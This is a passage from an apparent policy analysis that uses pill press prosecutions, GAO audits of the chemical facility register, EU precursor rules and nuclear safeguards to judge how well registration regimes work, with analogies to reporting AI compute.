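In the largest case about Form 452, the online marketplace eBay agreed in January 2024 to pay $59 million to settle civil claims under the Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug law. In the *Settlement Agreement*, the Justice Department alleged that since October 2015 people had bought thousands of high-capacity presses through eBay, each able to make thousands of pills an hour, and that the vast majority went to home addresses. It alleged that eBay had not checked buyers' identification and had reported none of the sales to the DEA on Form 452. It also alleged that hundreds of buyers had bought counterfeit dies, the metal moulds that give a tablet its shape and the markings of a real medicine. Prosecutors later convicted many people who had bought presses on the site, often in cases involving counterfeit pills.

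eBay specifically denied that the reporting law applied to it, and it admitted no liability. The argument is not a silly one. Other people list the goods on eBay and other people buy them, while eBay earns a percentage of the price. It could say that its sellers distribute pill presses and that it only runs the place where they do so. The government pointed to the services that eBay provides to help buyers complete a purchase. Because the two sides settled, no court decided which of them was right, and another marketplace could give the same answer tomorrow.

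If the law does not cover the marketplace, the duty rests on every individual seller who uses it. Officials would have to find and instruct many people, many of whom might sell only one or two machines and never have heard of the form. Naming the marketplace in the law would instead put the duty on one company that already holds the record of every sale and has a reputation to protect. The same choice comes up with compute. If the duty named only chip owners and developers, a broker who resells time on somebody else's chips could reply as eBay did.

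The settlement committed eBay to keep pill presses off its site, ban counterfeit dies, and report on its compliance for 36 months, until January 2027. The claim was about missing paperwork, but eBay did not become a filer under the settlement. It accepted a private ban that is stricter than anything in the paperwork rule. How much the ban achieved depends on whether buyers could find presses elsewhere.

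### CapsulCN and Chen

CapsulCN International, a Chinese company, sold pill-making equipment through its own English-language websites and online marketplaces. A federal grand jury charged the company and three of its staff with smuggling, drug-law and money-laundering offences in April 2025. According to the *Indictment* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, CapsulCN shipped more than 21,000 packages into the United States between January 2017 and September 2022, and customs authorities seized about 265 of them, or 1.3%.

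The indictment counts packages, not pill presses, so the chance that customs would stop a press could be higher or lower than 1.3%. The company also sold dies, spare parts and pill ingredients, some of them presumably to lawful customers, and one machine could account for more than one package. The rate for presses would have to be very much higher before it mattered to a seller. A seizure also did not always end a sale. Prosecutors allege that in 2013 a customer complained that the authorities had seized and destroyed an encapsulating machine under DEA rules, and the company sent another one. A desktop press fits on a table, so it is a poor comparison for large AI clusters, which nobody can send through the post, but a fairer one for the chips that go into them.

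The indictment contains some evidence that the reporting rule had an effect. In 2016, prosecutors say, a saleswoman asked a customer, "do you have DEA number, if not, the price will be higher". Buyers who could not file were paying extra, or at least the seller expected them to. But the press they were discussing cost $7,250 and could make about 388,800 tablets a day. Any plausible surcharge would be trivial for someone who meant to sell counterfeit pills, though it might well deter an honest hobbyist.

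Xiaofei Chen sold equipment for a company linked to the same group. The *Criminal Complaint* (2024) in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas describes an interview with her at the Dallas/Fort Worth airport in April 2023. Chen first told an investigator that customers had to complete Form 452 before buying, but later said that she sent them the instructions after shipping the machine. She admitted never checking with the DEA whether a customer's identification number was genuine. She expected customs to seize anything that lacked the right papers, and the investigator pointed out that customs does not inspect every shipment. Investigators later found messages on her phone in which customers said they could not obtain the form. According to the complaint, she also offered in the messages to ship in ways that would avoid attention.

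Federal agents arrested Chen at a trade show in Las Vegas in October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Indicted in El Paso, Texas, and Arrested in Las Vegas*. She pleaded guilty in April 2025 and was sentenced to 52 months that October, according to *USA v Xiaofei Chen* (2025), a case summary by the Partnership for Safe Medicines, which campaigns against counterfeit medicine. The two counts in her original indictment carried a maximum of four years, so the later charge she pleaded guilty to must have had a higher maximum.

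The CapsulCN case has not progressed as far. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Capsulcn International* still listed it as ongoing in mid-2026, and the charges remain allegations. Officials seized four of the company's web domains when the court unsealed the indictment, but all three individual defendants lived in China, which does not extradite its own citizens. A trial will probably require one of them to travel abroad, as Chen did.

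The DEA's estimate of 274 filers a year looks very small beside these cases. A person who buys a press directly from a foreign seller is importing it and has to file. The DEA's total also includes dealers, exporters and manufacturers, so if it is about right, fewer than 274 such buyers filed each year. Over the same years, a single Chinese company sent American customers an average of more than 3,600 packages of equipment a year. Even if only one package in ten contained a machine that its buyer should have reported, the filers would have been a minority.

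### How the investigations began

Neither of the Texas cases seems to have begun with a filing. In October 2021 Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the US agency that investigates smuggling, opened an inquiry into Chinese manufacturers who sold presses to counterfeiters. In September 2022 an HSI agent looked into Chen's employer, whose website named her as a sales contact. Agents interviewed her at the airport and searched her phone in 2023, and undercover agents then bought two presses and several dies. The agents also used a shipping record for verification, but only after they had identified their suspect. They compared it with a customer's messages and found a shipment to the same address under a false description.

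The Justice Department's *Chinese Company and Three Chinese Nationals Indicted for Unlawfully Importing Pill-Making Equipment* credits the CapsulCN investigation to HSI, the customs agency, the criminal investigators of the IRS and the postal inspectors, but not to the DEA, which runs the form. This suggests that the investigation did not start with the DEA's register, but it is not conclusive, because one agency can pass a tip to another without being named in the press release. Somebody probably did search the DEA's files at some stage, since prosecutors allege that the company failed to file and could hardly have known this otherwise. If so, the register served to confirm a suspicion that had come from elsewhere.

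The eBay settlement does not describe how the case began. It cannot have begun with a report from eBay, because eBay filed none. Investigators most likely traced presses back from the buyers. Police would arrest a counterfeiter, find a press and ask where it came from, and after enough such arrests they would see that many of the presses came from eBay.

Customs had its own leads, since officers seized CapsulCN's packages 265 times in under six years. That many seizures ought to have made the company stand out, but prosecutors list some twenty business names that it used, so the seizures would have looked like the work of many small senders until somebody connected the names. The investigation of the company began in September 2022, the same month the count of packages ends. Perhaps investigators asked for the shipping data then and the pattern became obvious.

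Three cases are a small sample, and the government chose to publicise them. The DEA told the budget office that Form 452 provides "important, timely intelligence" for identifying suspected traffickers, and it may well have opened investigations from suspicious forms without announcing how they began. It could respond to a form listing an improbable buyer with a quiet visit that never leads to a court case. But the cases do show that thousands of presses passed through eBay over more than eight years, and that CapsulCN operated for more than thirteen, without either being discovered through the register. Coverage (c in the formula) was zero for sellers like these, so detection depended entirely on u, the chance of discovery by other means.

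### The missing form as an offence and as evidence

The rule failed to stop these sales, but it was useful to the government afterwards, in two different ways.

Because failing to report was itself the violation, the government did not need to prove that eBay knew what any buyer intended, only that the law covered eBay and that eBay had at least negligently failed to report. This matters for a dual-use machine because a single sale can nearly always be explained innocently. The rule also made coverage the main question in the case, and eBay argued that the law did not cover it.

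Prosecutors used the missing form only as evidence in the criminal cases. Neither of the two counts in Chen's original indictment charged a failure to file, and nor does any of the 21 counts against CapsulCN and its staff. Prosecutors list the failure as one of several methods by which the company hid its shipments. To prove the main charges over the machines, they must show that the seller knew, intended or had reasonable cause to believe that a buyer would use the press to make illegal drugs. Form 452 makes this easier. In two undercover purchases in 2023, an agent told the seller that getting DEA clearance was impossible, and both times, prosecutors say, the seller shipped the press anyway. The DEA estimates that the form takes twenty minutes to complete. Some honest buyers may avoid it out of ignorance or a dislike of paperwork, and one CapsulCN customer wrote that their company was not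 yet ready to deal with the DEA. Still, a seller has reason to be suspicious of a buyer who insists on avoiding such a short form, and helping that buyer gives a jury reason to suspect the seller.

The penalty for a buyer who illegally imports a press can be light. *Two Butte men sentenced for crimes stemming from illegal importation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Montana, describes a case over two presses from China in which one man received three years of probation and a $4,000 fine after pleading guilty to illegal importation. His co-defendant's two-year prison sentence was for possessing drugs he intended to distribute. If these sentences are typical, counterfeiters risk a much lighter penalty for illegally importing a press than for counterfeiting, so the register adds little deterrence.

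### What a national registry would change

Several members of Congress want each pill press to be individually identifiable. The most ambitious proposal is the STOPP Act (*H.R. 1100*, 2025), which Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced in the U.S. House. It would require manufacturers, distributors, importers and exporters to put a permanent serial number on each machine and each critical part, register them with the Attorney General, and report each sale, import, export or destruction. The resulting National Pill Press Registry would include each machine's location.

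The bill would license the trade in presses as well as register the machines. Anyone who makes, imports, exports or deals in presses would need a yearly "registration" that the Attorney General could refuse after looking at the applicant's criminal record, experience and safeguards. Officials could inspect the applicant's premises, and dealers would have to keep records for ten years instead of two.

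A milder approach has made more progress. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *Fight Illicit Pill Presses Act* (2025) would require serial numbers and add them to the reports that sellers already owe the DEA. In July 2026, a House committee took up similar provisions in the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8005* (2026), which rewrites the Stop Pills That Kill Act. The bill cleared the committee that month, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Congressman Gabe Evans' Stop Pills that Kill Act Clears Committee* (2026). The STOPP Act was still in committee at the time. Any of these bills that has not become law when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

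| | Present rule | Stop Pills That Kill Act (July 2026 text) | STOPP Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | None | On machines, punches and dies | On machines and critical parts |
| Who reports | Makers, distributors, importers, exporters, and brokers of international sales | The same, plus anyone who sells or delivers, and brokers of domestic sales | Much as now, extended to critical parts |
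| Central list of machines | None | None | Yes, with locations |
| Permission to trade | None | None | Yearly, and officials can refuse |
| Inspection | Required records | Required records | Dealers' premises and ten years of records |

The July text is milder than the STOPP Act but does more to cover marketplaces such as eBay. American law already counts anyone who brings a buyer and a seller together as a broker, but only for international deals. The July text would extend this definition to domestic sales of machines, so that it would describe a marketplace almost exactly. The STOPP Act leaves the definition of who must report largely unchanged and refers to those who sell or distribute, so a marketplace could still argue that it does neither.

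A serial number would help police who have already found a press. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, explained this purpose in *Pallone Remarks at Health Markup of Three Bills to Address Counterfeit Drugs* (2026), but worried that the new offences might catch people who did not know what a press was for. An officer could use the number to trace the press to its last reported sale and ask the seller about the buyer. A press without a number would probably be outside the system.

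None of this would have made CapsulCN file Form 452. A company that ignored that form would presumably ignore one with a space for a serial number, and its presses would arrive unmarked. The July text would punish people who possess a press knowing that somebody has removed or altered its number, but that wording does not seem to cover a press that never had one. The STOPP Act's registry has a different weakness, because the duty to register falls on the trade and not on the user. If the vitamin company in Ohio moved its press across town, the registry might still show the old address unless the Attorney General's rules required an update.

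Presses already in use are a further difficulty. All three bills would leave the Attorney General to decide how to number them, and nobody has a list of them. The owners who come forward are likely to be the lawful ones, as in the earlier example of 1,000 owners and 20 counterfeiters.

### The presses that nobody found

Prosecution and seizure records cover only the presses that authorities found, so they can't show how many escaped detection. Police have seized illicit presses in 43 states, and these are thought to be only a small number of those that traffickers use, according to the Office of Sen. John Cornyn. The state count shows little more than that the problem is widespread. A rise in seizures would be as ambiguous as the laboratory counts in Queensland, and counts of smuggled AI chips have the same flaw.

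The CapsulCN figure is valuable because investigators learned how many packages the company had sent, so they could calculate the share that customs had caught. But it describes a single seller, one that attracted attention by advertising widely and attending trade shows. More careful sellers may have lost a smaller share of their packages, or none.

Investigators could roughly estimate how many presses traffickers have obtained by comparing two lists, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller's records show 2,000 presses delivered to traffickers, and that police seized 300 presses of all makes without using those records. If 30 of the seized presses came from that seller, police found 1.5% of the seller's presses. If they found other sellers' presses at the same rate, traffickers obtained about 300 ÷ 0.015 = 20,000 in all.

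The method fails if the lists are not independent. If police had found half of those 30 presses only by following up the seller's records, the fair comparison would use the other 15 and a total of 285 seizures. The estimate would then be 285 ÷ 0.0075 = 38,000, nearly twice as many. Without serial numbers, officers must match a seized press to a sale by its address or its buyer's name, and traffickers often falsify both. Each missed match reduces the apparent overlap and raises the estimated total. Serial numbers would remove much of this guesswork, except for smuggled presses that never had one.

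## Government audits of hazardous-facility registers

Court files begin with a crime, so they contain little about the many filers whom nobody suspected. An auditor can instead check a random sample of filings, or compare the register with another list to find gaps. GAO, Congress's auditor, did both with a national register of dangerous chemical sites.

### One questionnaire, two regimes

The register was part of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a programme that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in 2007 to stop terrorists from releasing, stealing or sabotaging industrial chemicals. DHS listed 322 "chemicals of interest" and gave each a threshold, such as 10,000 pounds for butane and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could turn into a weapon. Any site that came to hold a listed chemical at or above its threshold had 60 days to report its name,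 its location, and the chemicals and quantities it held, using an online questionnaire called the Top-Screen.

Software scored each site's answers to the questionnaire. A high-risk site had to assess its vulnerabilities, write a security plan and admit inspectors, who visited before DHS approved the plan and again afterwards. Any other site had no further duties unless its stocks changed. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), about 37,000 sites had filed by then. Four in five left the process after the questionnaire, and DHS ended up with about 2,900 high-risk sites.

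For most filers, CFATS was a registration-only regime, but about 8% faced much stricter regulation. DHS verified questionnaires only from sites it had already ranked as high-risk. Inspectors could therefore correct a site that exaggerated its danger, but they would probably never visit one that understated it.

### What the authorities knew about West

On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode when heated in a confined space. The federal Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), lists 15 dead and more than 260 injured. Twelve of the dead were emergency responders. The blast also damaged or destroyed nearly 200 homes, three schools and a nursing home.

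The company had told several authorities what it kept there. *Regulation of Fertilizers* (Shea, Schierow and Szymendera, 2013), a study by Congress's research service, found that in 2012 the company had reported 270 tons of ammonium nitrate and 110,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, another fertiliser, which forms a toxic cloud if it escapes. Under a 1986 law on emergency planning, sites must send such an inventory each year to state officials, a local planning committee and the fire department. The company had also filed a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but it had not sent DHS a Top-Screen.

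It is uncertain whether the ammonium nitrate alone required a filing. DHS counted this fertiliser only if it was in packaging fit for transport, and DHS never visited the plant to learn how the company had stored it. The ammonia more clearly required a filing, because the threshold was 10,000 pounds and the company had declared eleven times that amount elsewhere. DHS had temporarily excused farms from filing, but not retailers.

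No agency combined these filings, for several reasons. The yearly inventories stayed with state and local officials, and each state decided whether to share them. EPA's list of chemicals left out ammonium nitrate. DHS did not give its register to the federal workplace safety agency, although its officials knew of no rule against doing so. A university in Dallas ran a database with inventories from more than half the states, but DHS considered it incomplete and did not use it to look for non-filers. The easiest way to find the West facility was through its ammonia, which EPA's list did cover. Comparing that list with the DHS register would probably have exposed the missing Top-Screen.

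It is much less clear that a Top-Screen would have saved anyone. DHS thought the plant might not have ranked as high-risk even if it had filed, and the programme was meant to stop terrorists, not fires. The local inventory was meant to help firefighters, and the company had filed it. According to a passage of the Chemical Safety Board's report quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2016), a partisan outlet, there was no indication that this filing led to any planning for an ammonium nitrate emergency. The Chemical Safety Board also lists a lack of planning for an incident at the plant among the factors behind the responders' deaths. In the earlier formula, c failed for DHS because the company did not file, and r failed for the local authorities because they received the information and seem to have done nothing with it.

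### How many sites were missing

After the explosion, members of Congress asked how many American sites held ammonium nitrate. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) could not give a total. The DHS register showed 1,345 sites in 47 states as of August 2013. The auditors tested it by asking for lists from four states that together used about 55% of the country's ammonium nitrate fertiliser. Texas and Alabama supplied their lists. Missouri and Tennessee would only answer written questions about named sites, so the auditors could not get site names from them.

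In Texas, the auditors compared the DHS register with the state's emergency inventories and with a separate state register of businesses that make, store or sell ammonium nitrate. The three lists together contained 189 sites, of which 52 were on the DHS register and only 17 were on all three lists. In Alabama, the state's inventories listed 57 sites and the DHS register listed 71. Together they covered 91 sites, with 37 on both. The auditors also checked customs records and found about 100 importers and exporters of a form of ammonium nitrate that might have required a Top-Screen. None had filed one.

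GAO does not call the missing sites violators. The emergency inventories had a threshold of 10,000 pounds and exempted fertiliser that retailers held for sale to final customers. The Texas business register had no threshold, and DHS counted only packaged stock. The auditors also matched sites by name and postal code, so a company that wrote its name in two ways could appear as two sites. The audit therefore shows that the federal list was a poor guide to where the ammonium nitrate was, but not how many owners had broken the law.

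The two-list method for estimating unseen pill presses gives 57 × 71 ÷ 37, or about 109 sites, when applied to Alabama, which is 18 more than the two lists contained between them. Conscientious owners probably filed with both authorities, which lowers the estimate, but some owners had to file with only one, which raises it. Nobody knows the size of either error, so 109 is not much better than a guess.

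Another limit of comparing lists is that it can find only sites somebody has already recorded. It misses owners who file nothing with anyone, so the number of non-filers found this way is a minimum.

### A distance that sites worked out for themselves

Sites with toxic chemicals had to report a "distance of concern" in the Top-Screen. This was the radius within which a released cloud could kill or seriously injure people, and DHS used it to estimate how many would die in an attack. Sites calculated the distance with an online EPA tool. For its 2015 audit, GAO drew 475 sites at random from the 36,811 that had filed. Of these, 91 had declared enough of a toxic chemical to need the calculation. GAO ran the tool again for each of the 91, using the chemical, quantity and terrain that the site had reported.

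They estimated that more than 2,700 sites, or at least 44% of those with such chemicals, had misreported the distance. These figures are from the low end of the range that the sample allows. The central estimate is 4,173 of 7,749 sites, or 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,798 to 5,822 sites. Somewhat more than half of the errors made the distance too short. One site with over 200,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia reported 0.9 miles instead of at least 2.4 miles. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the real danger zone was at least seven times as large as the reported one.

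Misunderstanding probably explains more of these errors than dishonesty does. A site reporting to EPA can take into account walls, drains and dikes that would contain a spill. DHS wanted those left out because terrorists might get around them, so a site that copied its EPA figure would understate the distance. This does not explain the sites that overstated it. DHS had not checked the answers because it assumed that companies understood the tool, but it already held every input and could have repeated the calculation without visiting the site.

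It is unclear how much harm the errors did. At the auditors' request, DHS ran corrected distances for the sampled sites through its own ranking software and found one site that might have belonged in the high-risk group. The auditors could not check this result because they had no access to the software. From that single case, GAO estimated that DHS had missed 85 high-risk sites nationally, with a range from 2 to 543. DHS called the impact "extremely minimal". That is fair if the true number is near 85, about 3% of the high-risk group at the time, but 543 would be nearly a fifth.

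This audit provides an error rate for ordinary filers, which the pill press cases could not. But the auditors checked only the arithmetic and took each site's quantities as given, so a warehouse that declared 5 tons and held 50 would have passed.

### Repairing the register

DHS looked for facilities that had not filed by comparing its register with other agencies' lists. The largest comparison that GAO describes was with EPA's data in 2013, after which DHS wrote to about 3,300 sites that seemed to be required to file a Top-Screen. Their replies are broken down below.

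| Result of the letter | Sites |
|---|---|
| Had already filed | 1,571 |
| Said that the rule did not apply to them | 361 |
| Had closed, held too little, had not yet filed or did not answer | 374 |
| Had to file | 1,056 |

Almost half of the letters went to sites that had already complied. The two agencies stored their data in different formats, so officials had to compare the records by hand in spreadsheets. The comparison still accounted for about two fifths of the 2,459 sites that first filed between 2013 and April 2015. Nearly 33,000 sites had filed in the programme's first three years, so new filings had already fallen sharply before officials began to search.

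By April 2015 DHS had classed 24 of the 1,056 as high-risk and was still assessing 44 others. That is 2.3%, or 6.4% if all 44 turned out to be high-risk, against about 8% of all filers. These non-filers were, if anything, less dangerous than the sites that had filed unprompted, whereas one would expect unregistered pill-press owners to be more dangerous than registered ones. The comparison probably found mostly forgetful or confused owners, since all of them had been open enough to appear in EPA's data. Officials told GAO that they were reconsidering whether such searches were worth the effort, but finding 24 high-risk sites without security plans may well justify sending 3,300 letters.

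A separate search in Texas after the West explosion led to 106 letters, and many recipients answered that they held no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria. E&E News reported in 2016 that EPA had also used the DHS data to identify between 13 and 15 plants that might be breaking its own rules. At least two were still out of compliance three years after the explosion.

State lists were harder to get. Only 14 of the 50 states had answered the DHS request by 2015, though California supplied information on more than 46,000 sites. Anderson (2019), in *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)*, reports that by June 2018 DHS was reviewing 43 lists from 34 states. DHS also hired a contractor to look for non-filers in supply-chain data, which could reveal owners who had never filed anything with any agency.

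In October 2016, DHS addressed accuracy by introducing a new Top-Screen. Facilities now reported the facts needed to calculate the distance instead of the distance itself, and DHS did the modelling. A regulator of training compute could similarly ask developers for the type and number of chips and how long they ran, instead of a total that each developer might calculate differently.

Officials also began to read the questionnaires before accepting them. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), they had rejected 1,956 filings from 1,799 sites by February 2018. Most had common mistakes, such as a wrong flammability rating or a missing entry for transport packaging. A careful reader can spot such mistakes on the form without outside information, so the check was not verification in the strict sense. Reviewers also did not examine the form of a site that registered for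 the first time and declared no listed chemicals, which is what a site hiding its chemicals would declare.

DHS then asked sites that had reported enough of a listed chemical to file again, and it ranked them with an improved method. The new results covered 29,195 sites, of which 3,500 were high-risk. Of these, 889 had been on the register before without being classed as high-risk, while another 430 sites lost that status. The re-ranking added far more high-risk sites than the comparison with EPA's data had. GAO does not separate the changes caused by better questionnaires from those caused by better modelling or changes in stocks. Even so, the results strongly suggest that DHS had more to gain, at least at first, from using its existing declarations properly than from looking for missing ones.

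DHS rarely punished anyone for failing to file. GAO counted five penalty orders against four sites from fiscal year 2015 to 2018, excluding two corrective orders that followed inspections. The penalties totaled $38,691.88, and only two of the five orders were for failing to file a Top-Screen. Officials preferred to help sites comply, which was probably sensible for owners who had overlooked the rule but gave deliberate evaders little to fear.

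### What the register was good for

The best argument for the Top-Screen is that it helped DHS decide which sites to inspect. In 2017, the busiest full year in GAO's figures, DHS carried out 1,571 inspections to check that high-risk sites were following their plans. At that rate, visiting all 29,195 sites once would take almost 19 years. Even with many errors, the questionnaire was a much better way to choose 3,500 sites than picking at random.

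The inspections showed why the stricter part of the programme was needed. GAO found that by February 2015, 34 of the 69 sites with a completed inspection report had missed at least one deadline in their approved security plans. DHS later said that sites had increased their security measures by almost 60% under the programme, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. If that is right, the increase came mainly from the plans and inspections, since sites outside the high-risk group had no duty to add security measures. The audits do not show how much safer anyone became. In 2018 GAO was still asking DHS to measure whether its inspections reduced a site's vulnerability to attack.

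Emergency planners got less from the register than they might have. The law requires sites to give local responders inventories of their chemicals, but more than 200 of the chemicals on the DHS list may fall outside that duty. DHS built a secure website to fill the gap. When GAO interviewed 15 local planning committees, whose areas contained 373 high-risk sites, 13 said they could not see the programme's data on the website. GAO did not choose the committees at random, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. In those 13 areas, firefighters could still respond to a fire without the information DHS held about the site, five years after the explosion in West, Texas.

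The register may also have led companies to keep fewer dangerous chemicals. In 2012 Rand Beers, a senior DHS official, told a House committee that more than 1,600 sites had removed all their listed chemicals and more than 700 had cut them far enough to avoid regulation, according to E&E News. Together, these sites equal about 6% of those that had filed by 2015. If the threshold prompted these reductions, it did so without inspectors having to order them.

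Whether the danger fell depends on where the chemicals went. A company that switched to a safer substitute reduced it, whereas one that split the same amount among three warehouses, each just below the threshold, mostly moved it out of the government's sight. Some owners may have cut stocks for business reasons or corrected an earlier mistake on the form. In 2012 Greenpeace asked for the names of the sites, which would have let outsiders check what had happened. A 2014 appeal ruling found that DHS had wrongly withheld them, but nearly two years later Greenpeace still did not have the list.

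The incentive probably came less from the questionnaire, which took little effort to file, than from the security plans, inspections and staff background checks required of companies ranked as high-risk. A compute threshold that triggers only a report would give developers a weaker reason to stay below it, which would mean less evasion but also less pressure to reduce whatever risk the threshold is meant to track.

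### What changed when the law expired

Congress had to renew the programme's legal authority periodically. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but the Senate blocked a motion to consider it (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). The authority expired on July 28, and GAO has since described the programme as discontinued. About 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical sites were high-risk at the time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency then running the programme, can no longer require sites to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, and it has stopped inspecting sites. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* encourages them to keep their security measures voluntarily.

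The abrupt end of a register should be a good test of its value, but so far the figures are mostly projections. Four months after the register ended, Kelly Murray, the CISA official in charge of chemical security, estimated that at least 200 new sites had acquired dangerous chemicals, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. Sites had also had to decide whether to admit about 36,000 employees whom the agency had not first checked for terrorist ties. The second figure is the old rate of 9,000 checks a month multiplied by four. In all the time the checks ran, they identified somewhat more than ten people with possible ties.

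These estimates measure what the government stopped seeing, not any resulting harm. Companies may have maintained their fences and alarms or let them decay. CISA lost its means of finding out on the same day it lost the power to require such security. Because registration and inspection ended together, even a clear rise in thefts would not show which of the two had been preventing them.

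## Comparisons of registration with stricter regimes

European rules on explosives precursors make it easier than CFATS did to separate the effect of a register from that of stricter controls, because from 2014 neighbouring countries controlled the same chemicals by different methods. The treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons provide another kind of test, because governments file declarations, inspectors check them, and in several cases omissions later came to light.

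### Bans, licences and registers in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 98/2013* (2013) barred the general public from buying seven explosives precursors above certain strengths from September 2014, and from owning or using them from March 2016. Member states could relax the ban by granting licences of up to three years to people with a legitimate purpose. For hydrogen peroxide, nitromethane and nitric acid, they could instead let anyone buy products up to a second, higher limit if the seller recorded the sale. States that already ran registers in 2013 could keep them for all seven chemicals.

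The seller had to note the buyer's name, address and identity document, the product and amount, the stated purpose, and the date and place. The buyer signed the entry, and the seller kept it for five years and showed it to any official who asked. Unlike an American pill press dealer, the seller did not have to send the record to anyone.

The European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, counted the regimes as of February 2018. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) gives these figures for the 28 member states of the time:

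| Regime for the seven chemicals | Member states |
|---|---|
| Ban on all | 12 |
| Licences for all | 8 |
| Ban on some, register for others | 5 |
| Ban on some, licences for others | 2 |
| Ban, licences and register, depending on the chemical | 1 |

Six states therefore used registers, and none of them relied on a register alone.

The Commission's main argument against registers was that some attackers, especially those who expect to die, have "no problem identifying themselves" when they buy. It wrote that investigators had reportedly found many cases after attacks in which the attackers had bought chemicals in different places and were already on a register under their real names. In the pill press case, CapsulCN allegedly avoided the paperwork, whereas these buyers gave accurate information that nobody read in time. In the formula, c was high but a was close to zero.

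It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. The Commission cites a threat assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, but gives no number of cases and names no countries. It says details could expose weaknesses or endanger investigations, which is a fair reason, but readers can't tell whether "a lot of cases" means five or fifty. Investigations that start after an attack also can't identify plotters whom a register deterred. The stricter regimes had gaps too, since all three regimes applied only to the general public, and some attackers bought restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to need them for work.

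The evidence on enforcement is firmer, because it came from the states that used registers. Most of them had no system for checking recorded sales and inspected only occasionally. One reported more than 250 checks, over a quarter of which found that sellers had broken the recording rules. The Commission does not describe how officials chose whom to check, so the rate for all sellers could be higher or lower. Another state said it had great difficulty enforcing its register on online sales. These replies concern practical problems and do little to defend registers in principle. The older case for registers is in the 2013 law, which notes that some states already had well-established registers and that the public widely used the three chemicals for lawful purposes.

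The European Commission was not a neutral judge. It had proposed licences for the whole EU in 2010, and lawmakers had added the other options. Its view also hardened within fourteen months. In February 2017, its *Legal provisions of COM(2017)103* (2017) found it too early to draw conclusions from the data on licences and registers. In April 2018, its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) stated that recording sales does not deter criminals or prevent them from buying. Between the two documents, the Commission gathered interviews, surveys and the states' own assessments. Of 273 businesses that received one questionnaire, 24 answered. The evaluation also had too little data to show any trend in the number of sales recorded.

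### Why licences looked better

By early 2018, people across the EU had applied for fewer than 1,000 licences, and authorities had granted fewer than 500. Processing an application took an official no more than about a working day, so all the applications together took less than five years of one person's time. Some officials and companies considered registers the least cost-effective of the three regimes, because sellers had to log every sale and officials had to inspect the logs. Registration may have cost more than licensing here, although it is usually cheaper.

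The small number of applications was also an advantage for security. In an invented example, shops record 100,000 sales a year, and five of the buyers are planning attacks. A search rule that flags all five and 1% of the innocent buyers gives the police about 1,005 names, of which about one in 200 belongs to someone planning an attack. Officials who receive a few dozen licence applications can look into every applicant before the sale. A register of the largest AI training clusters would probably be short enough to read in full, so it could have this advantage without requiring a licence.

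Licences were rare partly because most people did not need the stronger products. One state refused 99% of requests for hydrogen peroxide, reasoning that weaker solutions would do, while at the other extreme a state approved 86% of its licence applications. Some shops in licensing states stopped stocking the restricted products. Much of the effect the Commission credited to licensing may therefore come from making products scarce, which a ban also does.

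There is little evidence that officials checked on people after licensing them. In a survey of national authorities, 13 respondents (54%) said they never verified whether licence holders still met the conditions. A licence holder could change plans a week after approval without anyone noticing. The Commission also describes no attack that a licence refusal prevented, though such cases might well be secret.

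It does describe a case from 2015 in which a retailer in Germany reported a suspicious purchase and helped police to stop a plot against a bicycle race in Frankfurt. The buyer had reportedly given a false identity. A signed register entry would have held a false name, but the report alerted police to the seller's suspicion without their having to ask. All member states, whatever their regime, required sellers to report suspicious deals in these seven chemicals and eleven others. This is one case, however, and reporting varied greatly between countries because many sellers did not know of the duty.

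Buyers also crossed borders. One state reported at least six cases in which people from countries with stricter rules had bought chemicals there. These were only the cases that sellers or officials had recognised as suspicious, and arrests followed. Officials in several countries told the European Commission that more people were trying to buy online or in states with looser rules. Comparing neighbouring countries may therefore make strict rules look more effective than they are, because some purchases move from the strict country to the lenient one.

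The European Commission considered ways to repair registers. One was to recommend that sellers regularly send their lists to the authorities. Another, more ambitious package would have recorded sales to professional users and sent the data to officials in real time, but it also included a total ban for the public. The Commission judged the whole package too costly and abolished registers instead. Some states had already gone further than the law required by making sellers periodically report all their sales, but the case against registers is based mainly on registers that officials seldom looked at.

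The replacement law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, has applied since February 2021. Member states can choose between a ban and licences, and they must set up inspection authorities. Online marketplaces must now detect and report suspicious transactions themselves, so a company in eBay's position could not easily argue that only its sellers are responsible. Because so much changed at once, a later rise or fall in attacks would be weak evidence about the effect of ending registers.

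### What nuclear inspectors could not see

Nuclear safeguards start from a much more thorough declaration. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it, then reports every change. Inspectors check the reports much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

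MUF = (B + X − Y) − E

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals B + X − Y − E, where B is the amount of material at the beginning of a period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and E is what inspectors measure at the end. A hypothetical plant that starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180 should hold 520. If inspectors measure 519.6, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing 0.4 kilograms or whether somebody took it. Seals and cameras help them watch the material between visits.

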